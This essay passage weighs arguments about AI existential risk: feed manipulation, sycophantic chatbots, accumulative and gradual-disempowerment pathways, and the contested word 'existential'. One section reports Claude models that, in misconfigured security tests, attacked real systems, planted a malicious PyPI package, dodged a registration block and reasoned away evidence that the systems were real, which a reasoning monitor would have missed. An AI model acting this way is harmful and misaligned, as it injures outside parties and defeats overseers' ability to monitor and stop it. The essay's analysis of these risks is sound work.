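The technical version of this view comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximize clicks can change its users as well as look for posts they like. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he says, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making users more extreme. He blames this process for a resurgence of fascism and a weakening of democracy, and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do if "a few lines of code" did this much.

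To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a user clicks on 5% of ordinary posts and, at first, only 4% of extreme ones. After seeing 100 extreme posts, the user has acquired a taste for them and clicks on 12%. The table compares a feed of only ordinary posts with a feed of only extreme ones.

| Posts shown | Expected clicks, ordinary posts | Expected clicks, extreme posts |
|---|---|---|
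| 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 115 | 5.75 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 16 |
| 300 | 15 | 28 |

After 300 posts the extreme feed has earned 4 clicks from the first hundred and 24 from the next two hundred, nearly twice as many as the ordinary feed. An algorithm that looks only one post ahead compares the ordinary post's 5% chance of a click with the extreme post's 4%, and picks the ordinary post all 300 times. An algorithm that plans a few hundred posts ahead gives up one click over the first hundred posts but is ahead from the 115th onward. Its instructions don't mention politics, but the user's opinions are among the things it can alter to get clicks.

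People who fear superintelligence worry about the same pattern on a larger scale. Engineers give a system a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system raises that measure in a way nobody anticipated. A feed built to maximize clicks can distort a person's politics, and a far more capable system could do much greater harm.

### Do real feeds do this?

The ranking method described in the first section looks only one step ahead, but some systems look further. In 2018, Facebook engineers described using reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error in which the reward can come later, to decide which notifications to send. Their algorithm took future rewards into account, but they did not establish that it performed better than a version that didn't. Sending notifications is also a narrower task than choosing everything a person reads.

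The evidence that users change is better. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, discuss an earlier study in which people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it afterward. The study measured what people posted, not how angry they felt, and the feedback came from other users. It makes Russell's argument more plausible but doesn't show that any algorithm learned to exploit the effect. Harris told Wiblin that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had practically admitted that YouTube traps people in loops of this kind. The paper he meant, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, is a theoretical analysis of how such loops can arise and doesn't measure what happened to people on YouTube.

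The main reason for doubt is that changing a person is slow and unreliable, while showing them something they already like gets clicks immediately. The result in the example depends on the click rate tripling. If it rose only from 4% to 6%, the extreme feed would get 16 clicks from 300 posts, against 15 for the ordinary one. Chance alone moves a total of 15 up or down by about four, so the gain would be undetectable in any one user. A company with a billion users could still detect it, but only if its algorithm tracked people for long enough and tried the losing strategy first.

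Feeds can also make people more extreme without any planning. Suppose the one-step algorithm shows an extreme post one time in ten, simply to test what the user likes. After 1,000 posts the user has seen 100 of them and now clicks on 12%. From then on even the short-sighted algorithm prefers extreme posts. The user ends up in the same place, and so does the country if this happens to enough people. (How often it happens is a matter for the experiments on feeds and polarization, which come later.)

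The difference matters a lot for Russell's argument about future AI, though, because an algorithm that had learned to manipulate people as a means to its goal would be a small, primitive example of what he fears. An algorithm that produces the same result by accident is more like a factory that pollutes a river. Russell has shown that a feed could learn to change its users on purpose, but there is little evidence that a large one has done so.

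### If governments failed with feeds

In the institutional version of this argument, companies released a technology they only partly understood, competition kept them from slowing down, and everybody depended on it by the time lawmakers paid attention. The same countries now face a more powerful technology, and proponents see little reason to expect them to do better. The argument doesn't require an algorithm that schemes or is even intelligent.

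Harris and Raskin structured this argument around three rules. A new technology creates new responsibilities, as when mass-produced cameras forced lawyers to invent a right to privacy. If the technology gives people power, it starts a race. The race ends in tragedy if the racers don't coordinate. Social media companies raced for attention. In a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, Harris says that AI companies, many of which make no profit, are racing for technological dominance. In another of the center's episodes, Raskin says that AI will matter far more to humanity than nuclear weapons did.

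Their most useful idea is entanglement, which occurs when people rely on a product so widely that a government restricting it would take something away from nearly everyone. An eighteen-year-old without an Instagram or Snapchat account loses touch with friends, reporters need Twitter to promote their work, and election campaigns run through the same few platforms. In 2023 Harris said this was why nobody had fixed social media feeds, and that society had to act on the new AI before it became entangled too.

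The record on feeds is bad, but there have been some improvements. Harris told Wiblin that YouTube had cut its recommendations of conspiracy theories and borderline content by roughly 70% to 80%, and that Facebook had reduced how often it recommended anti-vaccine groups. He offered these changes as proof that the problem had been real. They are equally good evidence that public pressure can work, though it took years and the companies themselves decided how far to go.

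Feeds may also be unusually hard to regulate. Many of the posts are legal speech, researchers disagree about how much damage they do, and politicians use the platforms to win elections. An AI system that threatened to kill everyone would also threaten lawmakers and their children. Aviation is a more encouraging precedent, because governments made flying very safe, but they did so largely by investigating crashes, and no one would be left to investigate an extinction.

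Recent events offer evidence both for and against this view. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 Noema essay, recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. The company couldn't do this selectively, so it disabled them for every customer within hours. Noema's contributors take the episode as a sign that AI is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it. The order was certainly clumsy. But a government that can get the country's most advanced models switched off that quickly has some power over AI, and nothing in the history of social media would have led anyone to expect it.

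### How much a warning sign should change your mind

The value of a warning sign depends on how well it helps tell whether a fear is true or false. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the fear is true divided by its probability if the fear is false.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that people will lose control of a much stronger AI. You then learn that companies let feeds amplify misinformation for a decade while governments did little. If this is twice as likely in a world where people will lose control of AI as in one where they won't, the odds double to 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%.

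The answer depends on how much more likely misinformation is if the fear is true than if it is false, and it is easy to overestimate this ratio. A government that would take superintelligence seriously might well have been slow about Facebook too, since it would have faced the same free-speech objections and lobbyists. If misinformation is only 1.2 times as likely when the fear is true, the chance that the fear is true rises from 10% to about 12%. If misinformation is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 10%, however many people were hurt. A trivial glitch can therefore be a better warning sign than a terrible harm.

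People also tend to count the same evidence several times. Someone might treat vaccine rumors, election lies and conspiracy groups as three separate warnings, each with a ratio of two. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 8 to 9, or 47%. But if one business model produced all three, anyone who knows about the first should already expect the others, so they add much less. The calculation also has to include good news. If YouTube's changes are half as likely in a world that will lose control of AI as in one that won't, they bring the 18% back down to 10%.

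Amplified misinformation is weak evidence for the technical fear. A feed that promotes a false story because people comment on it is doing what its engineers built it to do, and you would expect that whether or not superintelligence turns out to be controllable. Misinformation is somewhat better evidence of institutional failure, because it involves some of the same companies and the same kind of race. But the 18% in the example is a chance of losing control, and extinction would require further steps.

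### Chatbots that flatter

Harms from chatbots should be better evidence of future danger, because the systems people fear are likely to be chatbots' successors. One of these harms also resembles Russell's story. Developers train a chatbot partly on human ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. Research that Li and colleagues cite found that this kind of training can favor answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones, a problem called sycophancy. Developers did not intend this, but they rewarded approval as a stand-in for good answers.

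In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version praised users' ideas almost regardless of quality. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including clicks on the thumbs-up button. That same year, newspapers reported on people who, after weeks of talking to a chatbot that kept agreeing with them, became convinced that they had made a world-changing discovery or uncovered a conspiracy. Such reports can't show how common these delusions are, or whether some of these people would have become ill anyway.

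Controlled studies have found less dramatic effects. In one that Li and colleagues describe, people who talked repeatedly with a sycophantic AI over three weeks changed how they sought advice and became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. In another, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found that the kind of conversation had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but that may be because people whose lives are going badly have more reason to talk to one.

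Li and colleagues, computer scientists at Arizona State University, drew on these studies to ask what social media can teach us about AI. They see reasons why a chatbot might influence a person more strongly than a feed does. A chatbot can write a new reply to an objection, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. It can also infer a fear or weakness from what somebody tells it, remember this in later sessions, and use what it learned from a question about work when answering one about a marriage. The researchers call this a hypothesis, and they use the history of social media as a guide to what should be examined, "rather than proof that the two technologies produce identical effects".

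Li and colleagues' caution also applies to the "first contact" comparison. Harris and Raskin talk as if the effects of social media, the first contact, could predict those of the next. On Li and colleagues' account, the first contact instead gives researchers a list of mechanisms to check, such as repeated exposure and rewards for certain kinds of speech, each of which could be stronger, weaker or absent in a chatbot. Li and colleagues also warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful, since some people feel less lonely after using an AI companion.

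Flattery by chatbots is probably a better warning sign than misinformation. It occurs in the kind of AI system that people fear could become an extinction risk, it comes from the training method, and the developers didn't intend it. But OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed it within days, which is roughly what one would expect of a technology that people can control.

### Models that broke into real systems

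The most troubling evidence so far concerns what AI agents do when they work on a task alone for many hours. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a fuller account of how its Claude models had got into real systems during security tests. It added a fourth case to the three the company had disclosed in July.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside partner had misconfigured the tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. To get the email address it needed to register, it first looked for payment details and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that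 failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database.

Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then reran the model from different points in the transcript with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

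The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway because the company had the same name as the fictional one. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it detected its mistake, but it kept going in most reruns.

A company whose feed amplifies a rumor gets the engagement it wanted, whereas nobody at Anthropic wanted an attack on strangers. That difference matters for the likelihood ratio. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that its models would behave this badly. One of its monitoring systems, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because talk of a simulation in that reasoning led it to misjudge the behavior. If developers are going to lose control of stronger systems, early trouble should look something like this, with a model pursuing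 its task too hard and its makers unable to rely on its written reasoning. A ratio of two seems defensible here, though it would be generous for misinformation.

The same account contains reassuring evidence. The models stuck to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they hid their actions, worked with other agents or had goals of their own. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is still a lot, and the newer models may have behaved differently because this test really was a simulation. Anthropic is also judging its own products. Giving METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate is the right remedy, and the findings Anthropic has published so far are unflattering.

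### Why some researchers expect worse

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves, and he said this self-improvement was happening "faster than we thought". He does not base his estimate on the Claude models that broke into companies. "The risk from present models is low," he wrote, as Manx Radio reported.

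AI already helps with AI research, so each generation could speed up the next until people can't follow what is going on. Hubinger says that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for the system that might result. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, accepts much of this. He expects that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and that then "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him and collects several other estimates:

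| Who | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | Catastrophe from AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

Amodei's and Hubinger's numbers are similar, but they describe different risks. Amodei's outcome could include a dystopia in which everyone survives, and only Hubinger's has a ten-year limit. No one can calculate these numbers from past cases, as an insurer can for house fires. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be a way of expressing enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. That uncertainty makes the figure less precise, but 10% is still not a small risk.

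Surveys of the wider field give lower numbers. In "The A.I. Dilemma", Harris said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI, and asked whether anyone would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2023 survey of thousands of researchers included four questions about extinction or a similar outcome, and the median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. Harris's figure matches the highest of these medians, though few people would board a plane at 5% either. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the preoccupation with such scenarios altogether.

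Skeptics answer that a number from an insider is not an argument. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the September debate, named no dangerous project that a government could shut down and produced no emails or examples of executives ignoring a warning. She takes the risk seriously and credits him for giving up his Anthropic shares, but she thinks vague warnings are more likely to make people anxious than to change anything. Her complaint is fair to Coxon's post but less fair to the companies' critics in general, now that Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript.

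Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, disagrees with others about what the break-ins show. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, does it, and asks again. Millions of programmers use such agents every day without alarm. The ones that attacked real systems had hacking tools, weakened safeguards and hours or days without supervision. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He proposes that the companies stop building that kind of agent, and he thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

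Anthropic partly agrees, and thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack and more safeguards are running. But Newport's remedy depends on companies giving up the agents he accuses them of racing to make more powerful. If competition keeps them from stopping, he has described a good example of the institutional failure that Harris warns about.

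The deeper disagreement is about how far the technology can go, which studying how Facebook ranked posts can't settle. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. If he is right, the break-ins are a warning of serious hacking and perhaps deaths, but not of extinction. Hubinger thinks that AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving themselves, in which case their abilities may not stay uneven for long. The past year's rapid gains in autonomy, hacking and AI research itself have made Newport's position harder to defend.

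## The view that present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

Newport and Hubinger disagree about whether AI can become superintelligent. Some people think that even if it can't, decades of misinformation, hacking, surveillance and job losses from ordinary AI systems could add up to an existential catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh stated this view most fully in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

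### The decisive and accumulative pathways

Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" for the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes "abrupt large-scale events" that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's potential. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It won't let people switch it off, it takes over computers, factories and power grids, and it may eventually turn human bodies into paperclips too. The catastrophe has a single cause, which nothing is strong enough to resist.

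The accumulative pathway begins with "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". These wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to serious harm. She thinks researchers have neglected the pathway because they treat social harms and existential risks as separate subjects, and she cites Hinton's dismissal of Gebru's concerns as an example. If she is right, the harms that worry Gebru could grow into the kind of catastrophe that worries Hinton, though some people would presumably survive a collapse.

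### How a small failure spreads

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to explain how minor harms could bring down a civilization. Systems analysis is the study of how the parts of something complicated, such as a power grid or an economy, affect one another. She describes four stages, which the vaccine rumor from the first section can illustrate.

The process starts with a disturbance, such as a false story that a vaccine causes infertility. The disturbance spreads through the connections between parts of society. Parents who believe the story refuse other vaccines as well, and outbreaks fill the hospitals. The effects then start to strengthen their own causes, creating a cascade. The government makes vaccination compulsory, which convinces more people that officials are hiding something and makes them readier to believe the next rumor. Finally, society may cross a threshold beyond which even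 a small disturbance produces an abrupt change.

Vaccination has a threshold above which outbreaks die out. Suppose one person with measles would infect 15 others in a population without any immunity. The threshold is then 14 in 15 people immune, or about 93%. At 95% immunity, each case infects 0.75 others on average, so an outbreak shrinks. At 92%, each case infects 1.2 others, so it grows. A rumor that persuades three people in a hundred not to vaccinate can therefore turn what would have been a few cases into an epidemic.

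Kasirzadeh thinks economic, political and military systems can reach tipping points too, and that trouble in one spreads to the others. For instance, a government that loses public trust may fail to stop a financial panic, and the panic then lowers trust further.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the pathway with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals use internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to break into homes. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, and people can't be sure that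 a message from a friend is genuine.

In one scenario of accumulating harms, years of propaganda have already turned people against each other when an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and hospitals and communication networks start to fail. The existing divisions make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

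In this scenario, misinformation has already eroded the trust that people need when the blackout comes, though it does not cause the blackout itself.

Kasirzadeh's vivid scenario doesn't quite fit her argument. She says that "a modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, yet she sets off the collapse with about the largest cyberattack imaginable. Even a healthy society might not cope with that, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed.

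The story also depends on many things going wrong together. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview from 2020, Ord explained why he finds it hard to give such "double catastrophes" a high probability. If two disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance and are unrelated, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Likewise, if the five harms in MISTER are unrelated and each has a 50% chance of becoming severe, the chance that all five do is about 3%. But if one technology drives all of them, so that they arrive together or not at all, the chance is 50%. Kasirzadeh gives good reasons to expect some connection but doesn't estimate how strong it is. Rob Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, suspected that people find these stories convincing partly because of their detail, even though each added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

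### Misinformation as a risk factor

Someone who finds the perfect storm far-fetched can still accept the weaker claim that misinformation is a risk factor. Ord measures a risk factor by how far the total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared. He puts the total for the next century at one in six, and guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of it, or more than one percentage point. He thinks asteroids pose far less risk than this, although an asteroid could destroy humanity directly and a war probably wouldn't.

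The same method works for misinformation. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that will end civilization unless people respond well, and a 20% chance that the response fails. The chance of catastrophe is 1% × 20% = 0.2%. Now suppose that false stories about vaccines and quarantines raise the chance of failure to 30%. The chance of catastrophe rises to 0.3%, so misinformation adds 0.1 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the result is large. It equals 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war over a century. If that seems too high for vaccine rumors, at least one of the invented numbers must be too high.

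How much risk misinformation adds depends largely on which danger it makes worse. In the example, misinformation accounts for a third of the total risk. Ord estimates the existential risk this century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. Misinformation's third would be 1 in 30,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 90 for engineered ones, which is more than 300 times as large. Someone who doubts that anybody will engineer a pathogen that dangerous therefore has much less reason to count vaccine rumors as an existential risk factor.

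Risk factors can also overlap. Suppose the chance of failure is 20%, and rises to 30% only when misinformation is widespread and health agencies are also short of staff. Fixing either problem removes the whole 0.1 points. Campaigners against misinformation and campaigners for bigger health budgets can each claim all of that reduction, but adding their claims together would count it twice.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces routes from existing AI to existential risk that don't require AI to match human intelligence. Several involve changes in who holds power. Countries that believe they are in an AI arms race may skip safety precautions, stop cooperating on other dangers and drift toward war. Surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, while technology companies have become powerful enough to resist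 governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The parties eventually reached an agreement, but the dispute suggests that governments may also struggle to make Facebook change its feed.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen aim to show that such routes exist, but don't estimate how much risk each one poses. They also leave out most of AI's benefits, though they think it could help people respond to existential risks. A full estimate of AI as a risk factor would have to subtract any reduction in risk from that help.

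### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without blackouts or riots. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect it matters more, though less obviously, that the systems can't run without people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, labor and soldiers has a reason to educate and listen to them.

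If AI replaces human workers, governments can live on taxes from AI profits and lose one reason to serve their citizens. Companies that keep people in charge lose out to faster and cheaper rivals that don't. The winners use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect themselves. In this scenario, people in general could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

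Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces or where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. They think this second outcome could plausibly end in human extinction, which makes theirs one of the few arguments that lead from gradual change to extinction in the strict sense.

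Misinformation is part of the argument about culture. Until now, destructive ideologies have been limited because they eventually lose the believers they ruin. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another could sustain such an ideology without human believers. AI could also produce conspiracy theories faster than people learn to recognize them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalization and social media addiction.

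In gradual disempowerment, society's systems keep working well but serve something other than people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario they break down. Gradual disempowerment needs no triggering shock, but it does need AI that can replace people in nearly every job, so today's harms are at most its early stages. For example, a feed that amplifies a false story still depends on human readers, because advertisers pay for their attention.

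### Polycrisis

A polycrisis is a group of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), an Oxford philosopher, argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could produce one. Bales expects AI to cause several kinds of harm, thinks their combined damage could be far greater than the sum of their separate effects, and suggests that it could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

The main mechanism is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in Britain. Rich people can escape to private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix a problem may have the least reason to. Disinformation makes agreement harder, as Tristan Harris also argued.

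Bales considers this account complementary to Kasirzadeh's, but it relies less on general systems theory and less on a single story about the future. Kasirzadeh's account ends in collapse, while Bales mainly discusses outcomes in which someone or something gains lasting control. A few people, companies or countries might dominate everyone else. AI systems might make most of the important decisions because everyone who refused to delegate fell behind. Or AI systems might seize power from a society too divided to stop them.

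Accumulated harms could make a decisive AI takeover easier. An AI system that would fail against a healthy society might succeed against one already dealing with several other crises. Someone who fears only superintelligence therefore has a reason to care about misinformation, even if misinformation could never cause a catastrophe by itself.

Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA engineers study the ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. For that purpose, it makes sense to leave out most of the developments that could lower the risk, such as AI strengthening computer security or a bad accident leading to better regulation. But because it leaves them out, the argument can't be used to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Bales even notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so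 far.

### Must a catastrophe be a single event?

One objection comes from the definition of existential catastrophe. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that he meant a single decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Some AI laws similarly cover only harm from a single incident. If Ord's wording is right, then misinformation, hacking and job losses could not add up to an existential catastrophe, however bad things got.

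This matters less than it seems to, because Kasirzadeh's scenario does have a decisive moment, the night of the blackout. Society's weakness builds up beforehand. Greaves discusses the distinction between being an existential catastrophe and causing one. A feed that amplifies false stories could be one of the causes, though it would never be the catastrophe itself.

Gradual disempowerment fits Ord's wording less well, since there may be no particular day on which people lose control. But if humanity lost its future over fifty years, it would be odd not to call that an existential catastrophe. Ord counts climate change as an existential risk, and it is also very gradual.

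### Thresholds and resistance

A more serious problem is that nobody has measured the thresholds. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people can refuse a vaccine before measles spreads, but no one can say how much distrust a democracy can survive. Kasirzadeh lists what setting such a threshold would require, including historical evidence, expert judgment and constant monitoring, but she leaves that work for later, and her graph of the two pathways has no units of time.

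She considers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything, and replies that complexity is an advantage because the world is complex too. She wants researchers to run computer simulations, and regulators in different sectors to share data, as financial regulators do to spot risks to the whole banking system. These proposals are sensible, but a regulator who doesn't know where the threshold is can't tell whether a country is close to it. Without a measurement, people who hold this view can also explain any year without a collapse by saying that the threshold hasn't been reached yet.

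Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process. People who are losing their jobs or freedoms tend to notice and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for limits on AI. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account their resistance only brings more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would band together to stop their own disempowerment, and answer that companies could use their growing influence over governments and culture to keep people from doing so.

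Jedlička's point makes a smooth slide into catastrophe less likely, but the loom-breakers achieved little that lasted. Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. A country that resists AI might avoid gradual disempowerment but end up with something closer to the perfect storm.

### Why wouldn't people recover?

Societies have recovered from disasters as severe as the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he couldn't see why civilization in New Zealand would collapse even in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests across much of the world.

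Kasirzadeh replies that past societies were far less connected than ours, and points to Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that its damage would be permanent, since the same connections later carried vaccines around the world. Her scenario describes how civilization might fall but gives no reason why survivors or their descendants could never rebuild it.

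Lasting control by someone else explains permanence better than collapse does. People can rebuild a ruined city, but they may never get the chance to overthrow a government that reads every message and no longer needs their labor. The outcomes described by Bales and by Kulveit and colleagues are therefore more plausibly permanent than Kasirzadeh's collapse. But many people would survive most of those outcomes, so the accumulative view is most convincing when it predicts something other than extinction.

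### Which present harms qualify

With enough imagination, someone could fit almost any harm into a story like these. Greaves gives the example of helping someone across a road. The small delay might affect who is born later, and one of those people might found a permanent dictatorship a century from now. It would be strange to call the good deed an existential catastrophe. Ord worried that the idea of risk factors could make work on existential risk "too diffuse". Better schools, for example, probably reduce the risk a little, and people could use that as an excuse to keep doing what they already wanted to do.

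*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) extends Kasirzadeh's view to declining shared prosperity and impaired learning, and compares their destabilizing effects to those of the industrial revolution. That revolution caused plenty of misery but left later generations far richer, so it is an odd precedent for an existential catastrophe. Li and colleagues are more careful, and ask only that people give the slow effects of daily chatbot use sustained attention alongside existential risks.

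Kasirzadeh accepts that many social harms have no existential implications, and says she chose the ones in MISTER for their potential to affect whole systems. A more precise test, based on Bales's mechanism, is whether a harm leaves an entire society less able to deal with its other problems. Surveillance and the concentration of power meet this test most clearly, because they also make the damage hard to undo. AI-assisted attacks on power grids and hospitals meet it too, and job losses would if they reached the scale that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

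Present harms can add up to a collapse only if they damage institutions that everyone depends on, as a camera network does when it lets a government identify every protester. Even a million cases like Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest, a fatal denial of medical care or a student's chatbot-written essay wouldn't be enough without that damage. Preventing the wrongful arrests and deaths is urgent for other reasons.

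Amplified misinformation can, in principle, add to existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists "epistemic erosion", the decay of a society's ability to work out what is true, among its accumulative risks. How much misinformation adds depends on how much feeds change what people believe and do. The pandemic example assumed that misinformation made a failed response ten percentage points more likely. If the true figure is a tenth of a point, misinformation adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, and great-power war deserves far more attention.

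## What the extinction framing is for

Two people could agree that misinformation adds 1 in 100,000 to existential risk and still argue about whether it belongs in the same category as human extinction. One wants to use the category to divide a limited budget, and thinks 1 in 100,000 is too small to spend money on. The other wants governments to acknowledge that false stories have ruined and ended lives, and considers the number irrelevant to that. Better evidence wouldn't end this argument, because they want to use the category for different purposes.

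Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call such an argument a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people who seem to be arguing about a thing are working out how to use a word. In one of their examples, people on sports radio argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the 20th century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he had run and what he had won. The two sides differed on whether "athlete" covers animals, so each was right by its own definition. They argued anyway, probably because "athlete" is a word of praise and they disagreed about whether a horse deserves it.

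The stakes are higher with "torture", because the law forbids whatever counts as torture. Under the United Nations' definition, an interrogator who causes severe suffering to get information commits torture. The US Justice Department once counted it as torture only if the pain was as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. Two officials could therefore agree on every detail of what happens during waterboarding and still disagree about whether it is torture.

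Meredith Whittaker's quarrel with Geoffrey Hinton over the word "existential" seems to be about which threats should get the attention the word attracts. Her reply makes sense as a proposal about that, though it doesn't prove her case.

*Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations*, a 2023 philosophy paper, objects that such negotiations are rarer than Plunkett and Sundell assume, partly because the speakers would have to be unaware of what they are saying. If nobody could use the word "existential", Hinton would presumably still worry most about machines taking control, and Whittaker about people AI is already hurting, so their dispute isn't only about the word. Plunkett and Sundell allow for this in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), where they say that a single exchange often expresses several disagreements. In the AI debate, those disagreements come largely from four purposes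 that people have, or suspect others of having, when they set extinction apart from other harms.

### Setting priorities

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for treating extinction separately. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. With today's population of 8.2 billion, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and leave 82 million, who could rebuild and have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable. The second war would kill those 82 million as well, making recovery impossible.

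Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives puts a number on the same idea. Whether that number should count is an ethical question. Beckstead says in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that the priority of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future, and on whether extra periods of human flourishing are worth less once there have been many. Someone who thinks nobody is wronged by never being born could reasonably consider the deaths of the 8.1 billion people alive today the larger part of the disaster.

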